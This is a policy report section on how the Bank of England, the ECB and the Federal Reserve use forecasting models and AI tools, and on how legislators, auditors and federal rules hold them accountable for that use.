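Two years later, MPC member Alan Taylor described a subtler version of the problem in *Central reservations* (2026). The market path for interest rates can be higher than the rates investors actually expect, because it includes a premium for risk. A forecast based on that path therefore includes tight monetary policy, which should pull inflation below 2 per cent in the second and third years. Yet the published forecasts had inflation at or close to 2 per cent. When the staff ran those forecasts through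 COMPASS, the figures made sense only if there was continued extra spending, from an unspecified source, throughout the period.

According to Taylor, this extra spending could be a by-product of the market path and of adjustments accumulated over many rounds, rather than anyone's explicit judgement. The spending did not appear, because households kept saving, and from February 2025 to February 2026 inflation and activity were consistently weaker than the Bank had forecast. Taylor thought policy in these forecasts was too tight, so he had a stake in the argument. But if he is right, a governor who told MPs why inflation would be 2 per cent in three years could have unknowingly left out part of the reason.

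Taylor calls the original design of COMPASS elegant and puts more of the blame on the rule about market rates. If he is right, better software would make the hidden spending easier to find, but the MPC would still have to change the rule to remove it.

### What the Bank had rebuilt by 2026

The Bank of England (2024) committed to all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations on the day he published them. It had begun replacing its data software in early 2023, and was considering both a redeveloped COMPASS and a new model less closely tied to theory. Clare Lombardelli, the deputy governor in charge, described the programme as the largest reform of the Bank's monetary policy process since it gained independence in 1997, according to King's College London's *Inflation views and the Bank's Bernanke Review reforms* (2024).

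The Bank has made the most progress in its work on forecast errors. In January 2026 it issued its first *Forecast Evaluation Report* (Bank of England, 2026), in which it tries to separate errors due to shocks from those due to its own models and analysis. Staff published the code with the report, and *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) documents the methods, so outside economists can now check how the Bank evaluates its forecasts.

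Renewing the models is taking longer. The staff have updated COMPASS and still use it, but in June 2026 Taylor described the structure under the central forecast as "still under renewal". He was still asking for a version of COMPASS that models the labour market better, which the Bank has admitted is a weakness, and for the second core model that the Bank had been considering in 2024.

The way the MPC presents its decisions has changed much more. Greene (2026), another member, lists a shift from a central forecast to scenarios, the use of policy rules to show how the Bank might respond in each, and a paragraph from each member explaining their vote. Bernanke had advised the Bank to improve its tools first and be cautious about changing its communication. Some of this gap was inevitable, because rebuilding models takes longer than redesigning a document. But each scenario is a departure from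 a baseline, so any error in the baseline also affects the scenarios.

### What MPs can ask

Four days after Bernanke's review came out, Lombardelli, who was about to join the MPC, appeared before the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which questions the Bank on monetary policy. Angeloni's *Incoming BoE deputy governor Lombardelli* reports that she told MPs many central banks had made "very large errors" because standard models could not cope with such shocks. City AM's *Bank of England ‘absolutely’ in for shake-up after Bernanke review* reports that she also promised a "shake-up". Her point about other central banks agrees with Bernanke's comparison, but it does not explain why the Bank had let its tools decay.

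Each MPC member answers to the Treasury Select Committee for their own votes, but the forecast was collective. Members have therefore often explained a vote by how far they stood from the forecast. In her February 2026 *Annual Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, Greene (2026) said she saw risks on both sides of the central projection but gave more weight to the danger that inflation would persist. To test that explanation, an MP needs to know what the central projection was.

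Two months later, with energy prices rising again, the MPC published three scenarios and no central forecast. It had omitted a central forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, and even then it gave a single path. Taylor's June speech included the path that the traditional method would have produced, which lay between the two milder scenarios. So the Bank could still calculate a baseline, but the public saw it only because one MPC member chose to publish it. Three scenarios probably show the uncertainty of an energy crisis more honestly than a single path. But they also make it harder for MPs to say afterwards that the Bank was wrong, unless the Bank tells them how likely it thought each scenario was.

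### Language models and live bank data

The MPC now gets some of its information through AI. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, said in September 2026 that the Bank was using AI models to turn company reports, survey answers and conversations with businesses into numbers, according to Moneyfacts' *Huw Pill warns economy is getting tougher to predict* (2026). The Bank also collects data from websites and analyses anonymised real-time records of individual mortgages and bank accounts. These sources could help with the old problem of slow reactions, because official statistics arrive late and statisticians often revise them.

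The Bank's regional agents visit companies and write reports on what they hear. Buckmann, Potjagailo and Rawat (2026), in *Artificial intelligence meets business intelligence*, used a language model to score from these reports how firms' prices were changing, and to divide the change among causes such as wages, materials and demand. The latest reports indicated marked cost increases after the conflict in the Middle East, though these were less broad and persistent than in 2022. An economist can check any score by reading the report behind it, which was not always possible with the patched forecast.

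Other staff have used language models to study the MPC itself. In *Narratives under the microscope*, Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov (2026) applied them to full transcripts of the committee's meetings from 2015 to 2017, which the Bank releases after eight years, and extracted each member's views on growth and inflation. Both sets of views helped predict votes to raise rates, but only views on growth explained votes to cut them. The research covers past decisions and is not a tool for making new ones, though an MP could use the same method to see where a member's stated reasons and votes diverge.

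A committee under the chief data officer and chief information officer governs the Bank's use of AI. *The Bank's artificial intelligence (AI) strategy* (Bank of England, 2025) allows AI systems to recommend decisions and, "where appropriate", to make them in specific tasks. Benford wants people in the loop at every stage, from development to use. COMPASS falls outside the strategy, and the Bank manages such models under separate policies on model risk. Benford described those policies five months after Bernanke had reported that many of the forecasting models were poorly maintained, so the policies had not given staff the time to repair them.

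The new tools will need those hours too. If the Bank switches to a newer language model that gives the same company report a 6 for cost pressure where the old one gave a 5, the series will jump even though no firm has changed its prices. Staff can catch this by running the old reports through the new model and comparing the scores, if the next forecast deadline leaves them time.

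## The European Central Bank's machine-learning model of inflation risk

Staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) use judgement to adjust their inflation forecasts, much as the Bank of England's staff do. Since late 2022 they have also had a machine-learning model to compare those forecasts with. The model, a quantile regression forest, estimates how likely inflation is to be well above or below what the staff expect. It provides decision support, since the ECB's Governing Council still votes on every interest rate.

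### How the forest produces a range

Most of the ECB's other forecasting models are linear, which means they assume that an extra point of wage growth always adds the same amount to inflation, whatever else is happening in the economy. Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2023) question this assumption in *Forecasting euro area inflation with machine learning models* because firms may change their prices faster, and by proportionately more, after a large shock than after a small one. A forest can pick up such patterns because nobody has to specify the shape of the relationship beforehand.

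*Density forecasts of inflation*, by the same three economists, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, describes how the forest works. The forest uses 60 monthly indicators, including business and consumer surveys, wages, commodity prices, unemployment and interest rates, as well as recent inflation. The data start in December 1991.

A decision tree sorts past months with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether wage growth was above 3 per cent. At each step the program tries different indicators and cut-off points, and keeps the split that best separates months followed by high inflation from months followed by low inflation. It makes no split that would leave a group with fewer than ten observations. A single tree tends to fit the past too closely and forecast badly, so the program grows 500 different trees, giving each one its own random resample of the past months and letting each split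 use only a random third of the indicators.

A simplified version with three trees shows where the range comes from. Suppose wages are growing by 4 per cent, unemployment is 6 per cent and many firms plan to raise prices. Each tree finds four past quarters that resemble the current one, and the last column gives inflation six months after each.

| Tree | Conditions that the current quarter meets | Inflation six months later (per cent) |
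|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wage growth above 3 per cent, many firms planning price rises | 2.1, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0 |
| 2 | Unemployment below 7 per cent, wage growth above 3.5 per cent | 2.0, 2.3, 2.5, 3.4 |
| 3 | Many firms planning price rises, unemployment below 8 per cent | 1.8, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0 |

Some quarters match in more than one tree, so they count more than once. The twelve figures range from 1.8 to 3.4 per cent. The middle two are 2.3 and 2.5, so the median forecast is 2.4 per cent. The second-lowest figure, 2.0, and the second-highest, 3.0, are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles, and the ECB shades the range between them in its charts. If the staff projected 2.4 per cent, the model would give no warning. If they projected 1.9, their projection would be below the shaded range, and the ECB would speak of an "upside risk", meaning a considerable chance that inflation will be higher than projected.

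The toy forest could not forecast inflation of 5 per cent, because inflation never went above 3.4 per cent after any of the matching quarters. The real forest also takes its percentiles from past inflation rates, so it cannot forecast a rate higher than any in its data.

### The record in 2025 and before

In *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) compared the model with the official projections of core inflation, which excludes energy and food, for each quarter of 2025. In the second and fourth quarters, the model's range lay mostly or entirely above the official projection, and inflation came out 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. The projection was more accurate in the quarters when it was nearer the middle of the model's range.

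This result is good, but it is weak evidence, because coin tosses would get the direction of both warnings right one time in four. The misses were also small. Over the previous two decades, the staff's typical error for core inflation three months ahead was 0.22 points, so a miss of 0.2 points is ordinary.

The model also had a timing advantage, because the ECB updates it several times each quarter, while staff produce one set of projections. For the first quarter of 2025, the model's forecasts ran from 17 October 2024 to 28 January 2025, four weeks into the quarter. Two of the four people who wrote the April 2026 account, Michele Lenza and Joan Paredes, had helped develop the model.

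The longer evaluation by Lenza and colleagues covers 2002 to 2022. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points, the measure that Bernanke used for the Bank of England. The last column gives the errors from always forecasting that inflation will stay at its current rate.

| Forecast | Forest | Official projections | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation, 3 months ahead | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
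| Headline inflation, 6 months ahead | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| Headline inflation, 9 months ahead | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Headline inflation, 12 months ahead | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.87 |
| Core inflation, 3 months ahead | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Core inflation, 6 months ahead | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Core inflation, 9 months ahead | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Core inflation, 12 months ahead | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

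The forest was about as accurate as the staff up to six months ahead, except that the staff were clearly better on headline inflation at three months. A year ahead, the forest did worse than assuming inflation would stay the same. Interest rates take a year or more to have much of their effect, so the model is least accurate at the horizon that monetary policy can influence most.

Scores for the whole forecast range, not just its middle, differed little between the forest and a combination of 500 linear models. For core inflation six months ahead, the forest scored 0.23 and the linear models 0.24, where lower is better. For headline inflation a year ahead, the linear models scored 0.88 and the forest 0.93. The forest adapted faster to the long period of low inflation before the pandemic, while the linear models performed better during the financial crisis of 2007–09 and its aftermath. Both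 had trouble forecasting the surge that followed the pandemic.

The test favoured the forest by using revised figures that no forecaster had at the time. But the staff could allow for information missing from the 60 indicators, such as an announced rise in value added tax or a new budget. Lenza and colleagues conclude that the forest should complement the ECB's existing models, not replace them, and their figures do not support a stronger conclusion.

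The model now faces a harder test than in 2025. Expensive energy had pushed euro area inflation to nearly twice the ECB's 2 per cent target by autumn 2026, according to iTnews' *AI limiting workers' wage bargaining power*. The data now include the 2022 surge, so the forest can at least forecast high inflation. But its advantage over linear models is in core inflation, and energy prices affect headline inflation mostly linearly.

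### From the model to the Governing Council

Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist and a member of its Executive Board, explains in *AI and the euro area economy* (2026) that staff use the median forecast from the quantile regression forest as a benchmark for their short-term inflation projections. They use the full range of forecasts to judge the risks around those projections and design scenarios. Lane has also presented the forest's results publicly, for example in speeches in October 2024 and March 2025, which Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2025) reproduce in *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking*.

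People can check or challenge the model's work at several stages. Before the model runs, economists choose the indicators and settings, and they can check any estimates they used in place of missing figures. Next, the forecasters see the model's median beside their own forecast and can ask why the two differ. ECB staff and the national central banks then agree on the projections, which the ECB publishes in March, June, September and December. The risk assessment also draws on other models and on a survey of staff views about the risks. Finally, the Governing Council can reject any of this when it votes.

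The forecasters are probably best placed to catch a mistake, because they know the data and see the raw output. By the time the analysis reaches the Council, the forest's contribution may be only a shaded area on a chart or a sentence about upside risks. A governor could still doubt that sentence, but wouldn't know to ask about the forest without being told that the sentence drew on it.

Staff did not simply copy the model in 2025. They had used it for more than two years, yet they published projections at the bottom of its range or below it. This may have been an override, as this report uses the term, and following the model would have brought the projections closer to the outcome. It was oversight only if the forecasters considered the model's warnings and rejected them, but Arce and colleagues do not explain whether they did so or whether some of the warnings came only after the projections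 were finished.

Using the model as a benchmark also makes it a weaker check on the staff's forecasts. Before late 2022, a close match between the model's forecast and the staff's meant that two separate methods had reached a similar answer. Now the staff know the model's forecast while they prepare their own. If they move towards it, the two forecasts will agree more often, whether or not either is right.

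### What judgement the model could replace

In a footnote, Arce and colleagues say that models like the forest may reduce the need for expert judgement, especially judgement used to make up for the limits of traditional models. This claim is fairly narrow, and there is some evidence for it.

In the earlier evaluation, Lenza and colleagues measured how far the forest's forecasts and the official projections each departed from the linear models' forecasts. The two sets of departures tended to go in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.4 at three and six months ahead and 0.3 at nine and twelve. The staff's models were almost all linear, so the departures in the official projections probably came from judgement. Experienced forecasters seem to have already been correcting for some of the patterns that the forest finds in the data. However, a correlation of 0.4 is modest and leaves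 most of the variation in the staff's adjustments unexplained.

Replacing that kind of judgement could make the ECB easier to hold to account. If a forecaster adds 0.3 points by hand because a linear model seems too rigid, the forecaster may be the only person who knows why. At the Bank of England, adjustments like this built up from one forecast to the next and hid the model's faults. But if a forest produces the same 0.3 points from published indicators, other economists can rerun and test it.

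Other kinds of judgement are harder to replace. For example, a committee cannot predict from monthly indicators how long a ceasefire will last. On 11 June 2026 the ECB raised its interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point, while the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England held theirs the following week. *Acting under uncertainty* (Jones, 2026) attributes the difference to the central role of judgement at a time when a ceasefire in the Middle East could be announced the day after a meeting and collapse soon afterwards.

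Letting the forest take over even the routine corrections could also weaken forecasters' ability to judge its output. Making the corrections by hand gives them a view of their own to compare with the model's. If they stop, they may still be able to read the output but have little to compare it with, and this loss of skill would be hard to notice as long as the model did well.

### What the model can and cannot explain

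Nobody can follow 500 trees by eye, so the ECB uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the factors that contributed to it. The program adds an indicator to every possible combination of the others and averages the resulting changes in the forecast.

Suppose average inflation is 2 per cent and a model with two indicators, wages and price expectations, forecasts 2.6 per cent. It would forecast 2.3 per cent from wages alone and 2.4 per cent from price expectations alone. Wages therefore add 0.3 percentage points when they are included first and 0.2 when they are included second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Price expectations add 0.4 points when first and 0.3 when second, so their Shapley value is 0.35. The two values add up to the 0.6-point difference between the forecast and average inflation.

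This lets the ECB explain which data changed a forecast. According to Arce and colleagues, wages and firms' selling price expectations were the main drivers of revisions to core inflation projections in 2025. An outsider can dispute such an explanation, for example by citing figures that show wages slowing.

But Shapley values do not show what causes inflation. Euribor, the rate at which banks lend to one another, is among the strongest predictors in the forest, and it follows the ECB's own policy. In the model, a higher Euribor goes with higher inflation later, because central banks raise rates when they expect inflation. Reading this relationship as causal would lead to the wrong conclusion that the ECB pushes inflation up by raising interest rates.

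The method can also credit the wrong indicator. From 2019 to 2022, commodity prices contributed very little to the forest's forecasts, even though energy drove much of the surge in inflation. Lenza and colleagues suggest that other indicators, such as inflation expectations, already captured the information in commodity prices. A governor who told legislators that the model attributed the surge to expectations would be describing the model correctly but might mislead them about the economy.

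More complex models may follow. *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026), a working paper that the ECB published in November 2026, uses neural networks and 122 indicators to estimate the persistent part of US inflation, and again explains the estimates with Shapley values. The model is research and not part of the policy process, but it has the same limitation: the Shapley values show what moved the model's estimate, which is not the same as what moved prices.

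### Mustacchi's case for a record

The ECB responds to worries about AI by saying that people make the decisions. Executive Board member Piero Cipollone said in July 2024 that humans must stay firmly in control. Agence Europe's *Piero Cipollone believes that AI presents both potential and risks for economy* reports that he also felt technology had not fundamentally changed the ECB's approach to monetary policy. Lane says that human experts carefully review all AI-generated output before use.

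In October 2026, Mustacchi asked what exactly the humans control. She argues that a system with no authority to make a decision can still shape it by influencing which risks and scenarios the bank takes seriously. She therefore finds the distinction between supporting a decision and making one less reassuring than it looks. Formal responsibility may stay clear, since everyone knows who voted, even as it becomes hard to find out who was responsible for the reasoning.

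Mustacchi's remedy is for accountability to reach back into the analysis. Where AI plays a material role, she wants the institution to be able to reconstruct:

- what the system produced
- who reviewed the output
- what limitations they identified
- whether anyone questioned or overrode the result
- who took responsibility for using it

She does not ask the ECB to publish every model or output.

The forest is a good test of her argument because it is more transparent than most AI. The method is public, and an economist can repeat a run years later if the ECB stores its data and settings, so the first item on her list is easy to supply. The other four are about people, and better software would not provide them. For the two warnings of 2025, the public can see the model's forecasts, the staff projections and actual inflation, but not who looked at the warnings or why the projections stayed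 lower. The ECB may well record this internally. If it does not, it is still true that people decide, but that does not help anyone learn from the miss.

Mustacchi's rule is open to two reasonable objections. The first is that it treats AI more strictly than people. A forecaster's hunch can move a projection as much as the forest can and is harder to reconstruct, so a record that covered only the AI would leave out the forecasters' reasoning. The Bank of England's experience suggests recording both. The second objection is that keeping the record takes work, and how much depends largely on what counts as a "material role". The forest would require little, because the ECB makes only four sets of projections a year, and a paragraph on each would cover the whole list.

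Oversight becomes harder as the ECB uses AI for more of its work. Its economists regularly interview large companies by telephone, and an AI tool now drafts the summaries and proposes numerical scores. According to Lane, this has cut the time for each write-up from about an hour to between 20 and 30 minutes. The ECB also wants to extract indicators from these texts and use them in forecasting. If it does, a language model's interpretation of an interview could affect a forecast, which could then appear in a briefing condensed by another AI tool. A small error in interpreting the interview would be hard to detect in that briefing.

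Lane warned in a November speech that results from language models depend on how researchers phrase their questions and on the training data, so the tools need careful validation (Bentzien, 2026, *Lane*). He was discussing analysis of the ECB's communication, but the warning applies equally to scoring an interview. Over 2026 and 2027 the ECB plans to move from experiments to using AI systematically across the bank, and it ultimately wants AI in most of its business processes. Lane promises traceability and compliance with the EU AI Act, but Mustacchi's list is more specific than anything in Lane's speech.

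### How the ECB answers to the European Parliament

The ECB is accountable mainly to the European Parliament. The EU treaty requires the ECB to present an annual report to Parliament and allows a parliamentary committee to hear the president and other board members. Dreher, Hernborg and colleagues (2024) explain in *The ECB's accountability to the European Parliament 2019-2024* that much of the rest of this relationship developed through custom. The two institutions put these practices in writing in an exchange of letters in June 2023.

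The Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs holds quarterly hearings with the ECB president. Since June 2022, its members have been able to ask a follow-up question in the first round, which makes it harder for the president to give only a general answer. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) can also send written questions at any time. The ECB publishes its replies, and sent 175 in the 2019–24 term. Parliament passes a resolution on the ECB's annual report every year, and the ECB has responded to these resolutions in writing since 2016.

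Dreher and colleagues used a language model to sort MEPs' questions by topic in the transcripts of 100 hearings from 1999 to 2024. In the 2019–24 term, about 70 per cent of the questions concerned monetary policy, the economic situation or economic governance, such as the EU's rules on government budgets. The other topics the researchers list include climate change, exchange rates and crypto-assets, but not AI. MEPs may still have asked how the ECB uses a forecasting model, since such a question could have been classified under monetary policy.

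Parliament came close to the subject in its resolution of 10 February 2026, when it invited the ECB to offer more insight into its "model-based assumptions". The ECB replied in its *Feedback on the input provided by the European Parliament* that information on the structure and inputs of its models is on its website. It cited a 2016 guide to the projections, a paper on one of its large traditional models and the latest article on the projections. The reply does not mention AI or the forest, although the forest had been in use for over three years and the paper describing it was already public. It covers how models work in general but not how staff used them in a particular decision, which Mustacchi's record would contain.

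Parliament has addressed AI in finance more directly, but at other institutions. Its resolution of 25 November 2025, which the same committee prepared, calls for meaningful human oversight of high-risk AI, particularly where it affects consumers. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* deals with banks and other financial firms, for example when they assess whether a customer can repay a loan.

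On 28 September 2026, the date of the ECB's *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs* (2026), ECB president Christine Lagarde said the bank must analyse how AI affects productivity, jobs, financing and inflation, according to cash.ch's *EZB-Präsidentin Lagarde sieht keine Hinweise auf längerfristig erhöhte Inflation*. These questions concern AI in the economy, but an MEP could also ask about AI inside the ECB, for example who had reviewed the forest model's warning for the second quarter of 2025 and why the projection stayed below it.

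Parliament's work on the digital euro, the ECB's plan for an electronic form of cash, shows that it can get to questions like that on a technical subject. The committee held ten special sessions on the digital euro between October 2020 and July 2024, and Dreher and colleagues found that MEPs' questions became more specific as the sessions went on. In September 2022, shortly after the ECB had chosen Amazon as one of the companies to build prototypes, all the MEPs' questions were about that choice. The outside experts who write papers for the committee's hearings could also read a table of Shapley values.

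### What the auditors may examine

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's supreme audit institution, has less scope to scrutinise the ECB than Parliament does. Article 27 of the ECB's Statute limits it to examining the "operational efficiency of the management of the ECB". A separate external auditor, whom the Governing Council recommends and the EU's finance ministers approve, checks the accounts.

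The ECB's Statute allows the Court to examine only one thing, whereas US law allows the GAO to audit everything at the Federal Reserve except specific excluded areas.

AI falls on both sides of that line. The Court could plausibly ask whether the ECB manages its AI programme efficiently, and whether a tool that saves half an hour on each company interview is worth what it costs. It could not ask whether the staff were right to leave a projection below the forest's range, or whether the Governing Council should have given the warning more weight. It is less clear whether the Court could check that the ECB keeps records of who reviewed the model. Record-keeping is part of management, but the ECB could object that these records are part of how it makes monetary policy.

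## How the Federal Reserve controls its own staff's use of AI

US federal rules require the Federal Reserve Board to publish how it controls AI and what its staff use AI for. The Board consists of the seven governors and their staff, and is separate from the regional Reserve Banks and the FOMC. The strictest controls apply to AI that weighs heavily in decisions about matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services, and the Board reports that it has no such AI.

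### The memorandum behind the controls

The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, took effect on 3 April 2025 and covers independent regulators as well as ordinary departments. Much of it is about adopting AI faster. When the White House (2025) announced it, an official blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing.

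The memorandum reserves its main safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
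- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

OMB also lists 15 kinds of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, forecasting crime and deciding benefit claims. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so an agency cannot avoid the safeguards by adding an official to sign off. The term "principal basis" leaves more room to avoid them, because an agency can always argue that its staff weigh the output against other evidence.

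Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, collect feedback and, when appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal. It must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but OMB does not define "suitable". The training should help reviewers understand the system, but nothing guarantees them enough time to check it or protects them if they override it and turn out to be wrong.

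### From registration to shutdown

The Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes how the Board applies these rules. Anyone who uses AI for Board work must document the use and submit it to the AI Program, the team that administers the Board's AI policy. The team checks whether the policy permits the use, then screens it by asking whether it is only an experiment or research, whether it is on OMB's list of 15, and whether it meets the definition of high-impact.

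A high-impact use needs the explicit approval of the chief AI officer. It also needs an impact assessment, in which the Federal Reserve Board considers the data, the purpose, possible harms to rights, safety or privacy, and the plans for security and testing.

The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, but only after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must recertify each waiver every year. The Board must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and must normally publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them.

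The Board supplements its paperwork with technical controls. It monitors its systems for unusual activity, displays warnings about forbidden uses, and can terminate AI that doesn't comply with its policy. Staff who misuse AI may lose access to Board computers or face discipline. These controls could catch an economist who pastes confidential data into an unapproved chatbot, but not one who believes an approved chatbot's wrong answer to a permitted question.

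Since 30 October 2026, the Federal Reserve Board has used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" on its pages where appropriate, because of an executive order of 29 September. Its chief AI officer is now called the Chief Super Intelligence Officer (Federal Reserve Board, 2026).

### A meeting summary and a bank ranking

Suppose a Board employee wants AI to summarise a two-hour meeting from its transcript, and registers the use. The use is routine, not experimental, but it is not on OMB's list, and no decision about anyone's rights or safety depends on it. The team would therefore probably classify it as not high-impact, so it would need no impact assessment. If the summary leaves out an objection, only someone who attended the meeting or reads the transcript is likely to notice.

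The Federal Reserve Board might not use AI to transcribe and summarise virtual meetings. Its *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* has a "no" beside that use and a "yes" beside summarising long reports. But American Banker's *Fed's Waller says AI at central bank has strict guardrails* reports that Governor Christopher Waller cited meeting summaries as a use at the Fed and called AI a fast and efficient way to produce minutes. Waller, who oversees the Reserve Banks for the Board, may have been thinking of them, or the Board may have started the practice after compiling its inventory.

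The Board's inspector general has stricter rules for a similar tool. In a pilot, software transcribes recordings from body-worn cameras, and each transcript is labeled "unverified" until a designated person has reviewed, edited and approved it. Every transcript gets this review, although the inventory classifies the tool as not high-impact.

The bank-ranking model is harder to classify. Since October 2023 the Board has used machine learning to help sort community banks by risk and decide how intensively to examine them. The model uses the financial reports that banks file with regulators. It is in regular use, and nothing on OMB's list resembles bank supervision, so its classification depends on the definition.

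If the model wrongly rates a bank as low-risk, examiners may inspect it lightly and miss a problem that later causes it to fail. The US government counts financial services as critical infrastructure, so the model is arguably high-impact. But the failure of one small bank hardly threatens the country's infrastructure, and examiners still reach their own conclusions. The Board chose "not high-impact" and entered "n/a" where the form asks for a justification. That may well comply with the memorandum, which requires written reasons only for uses on the list of 15, but outsiders cannot tell which argument the Board accepted.

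The label matters because monitoring would come with it. For example, the Board could count how many of the banks that later got into trouble had been in the low-risk tier. It may already do this, but the inventory has no information on it.

A related model, which sorts banks into high, moderate and low risk, has been a "pilot" since October 2019. Six years is long for a pilot, and OMB exempts pilots only if they are limited in duration. The Board does not need the exemption, however, because it classifies this model as not high-impact too.

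### Whether an interest rate model would count

Suppose the Board's staff built a model like the ECB's forest to estimate the risks to inflation, and the FOMC saw the results before voting. The model would count as AI under the memorandum because it learns from data. OMB excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so the Taylor rule would not count.

The random forest's forecast would probably not be "a principal basis" for the decision if it were one of many in the briefing. The answer would be less clear if a model recommended a rate and the committee adopted it at eight meetings in a row. OMB wrote "a" principal basis, not "the", so a decision can have several, and the model's recommendation could be one of them even though twelve people voted.

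The effect on people is just as hard to classify. A rate rise makes mortgages more expensive and puts some people out of work, and the definition covers "an individual or entity's access to" housing, credit and employment, so a literal reading could include monetary policy. But the phrase ends with "and other programs", which suggests that OMB had in mind decisions about particular applicants, such as refusing someone a loan. The right to appeal also makes little sense for an interest rate. A model that only informs a rate decision would therefore almost certainly fall outside the definition, and the Board could reasonably argue the same even of a model the committee routinely followed.

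OMB recognises the wider problem. Its description of AI risk includes AI that "merely informs" a decision, and cases where the people deciding do not know how far AI influenced them. This is close to Mustacchi's worry about the ECB. However, fitting this description does not trigger any of the safeguards.

The Board's policy applies to the Board's own work and to functions that it delegates to the Reserve Banks. It appears not to cover the use of AI in briefings that Reserve Bank economists prepare for their presidents, who hold five of the FOMC's twelve votes.

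One model already in use comes close to the hypothetical one. Since September 2019 the Board's Division of Monetary Affairs has had a machine-learning model that combines several methods to estimate the probability of an "economic event" within twelve months. The inventory does not identify the event, which could be a recession. In *AI*, a July 2025 speech, Governor Lisa Cook told economists that the FOMC "is not using AI in developing or setting policy", only to help staff with tasks such as writing, coding and research (Cook, 2025). The inventory entry and Cook's statement could both be true if the probability never reaches the committee, or if Cook was not counting older kinds of machine learning, but an outsider cannot find out which explanation is right.

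### What the checking agents leave for people

The Federal Reserve Board plans to have "supervisor and evaluator agents" help detect inaccurate or invented content. Human experts will evaluate "AI use cases" before use, a review the Board calls "human-in-the-loop". A use case is a tool and its purpose, not a single output, so experts who approve a summarising tool in March have not checked the summary it writes in June. On this reading, agents check the tool's outputs, and the last human check is left to whoever reads them.

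The agents could still help a great deal. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contain a serious error, and an evaluator agent catches 40 of the 50 without raising false alarms. Ten of the 960 summaries that pass are wrong, so the error rate falls from one in 20 to one in 96. But a person looking for the remaining errors would have to read 96 summaries, on average, to find one. These errors were also plausible enough to get past another AI system, and if the two systems are built on similar models, they may miss the same kinds of errors.

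People might do more good by checking the evaluator. They could compare a random sample of approved summaries with the transcripts, or plant known errors and see how many the evaluator finds. The plan does not mention such tests, though its risk-management team could run them. The team would need people who can still summarise a long meeting themselves.

### What the inventory shows and leaves out

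The inventory describes 38 uses individually. The Board had deployed 16 of them, was piloting seven and had not yet deployed the other 15. Bank supervision accounts for 21 and the Division of Monetary Affairs for three. The inventory lists all 38 as "not high-impact", and the Board left the section on risk management blank for that reason. The most demanding parts of the compliance plan, the chief AI officer's approval and the impact assessment, therefore did not apply to any of them.

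Only two of the 38 are generative AI. The Board reports chatbots separately, in a list of common uses that gives little more than the type of product and a range for the number of users. Between 1,001 and 5,000 people use AI to draft documents, and the same range applies to summarising reports and writing code. The list does not show which documents they draft or summarise, so readers cannot tell a briefing on inflation from a routine notice. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires an individual entry for any high-impact use, but the Board reported none.

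Some individual entries are not much more informative. For example, the field for the community bank model's output contains a remark about how its developers chose variables. The inventory's identification numbers run up to 56, but 18 are missing, with no indication of whether the Board retired, merged or withheld those uses.

Only a few entries in the inventory mention human review. One, for software that suggests what personal information to remove from public comments, includes the line "a human verifies the system recommendations". No entry covers the five items that Mustacchi wants a central bank to be able to reconstruct.

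### What Waller and Cook have said

In *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve*, Waller (2026) described how the Reserve Banks use AI and promised "human accountability for decisions". Staff sometimes have AI extract the key themes from background papers for meetings, which Waller specified are "non-FOMC" papers. This keeps the practice away from decisions on interest rates. But he also said that analysts use AI to find themes and shifts in sentiment in notes of conversations with businesses and community leaders. Economists use such information to judge the state of the economy. They still interpret it themselves, but if the AI misses a theme, they may never learn about it.

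Waller also said that "AI use is not optional", and that the Reserve Banks are writing it into employees' performance goals. He did not mention a goal for catching AI errors. Without one, an employee who spends an afternoon checking a summary against its sources might look less productive than one who accepts it unchecked. In April, Nextgov's *‘Faster and more disruptive’ tech underscores need to revamp the Fed's operations* (2026) reported Waller's view that the Fed has no time to "ruminate about changes for months and years". Waller wants the Reserve Banks to manage technology jointly but would leave monetary policy and economic research decentralised.

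Cook has been more cautious about using AI in analysis. In the July 2025 speech she cited a study by the Fed economists Leland Crane and Paul Soto, with Akhil Karra, on how language models handle economic data. Statisticians revise figures such as economic growth, sometimes years later, and the models often confuse the early figures with the revised ones. The models also suffer from look-ahead bias. If an economist asks a model to forecast 2008 using only what people knew in 2007, the model may draw on training data about the crash. It will then seem more accurate than it is, which undermines the usual check of testing a model on past data.

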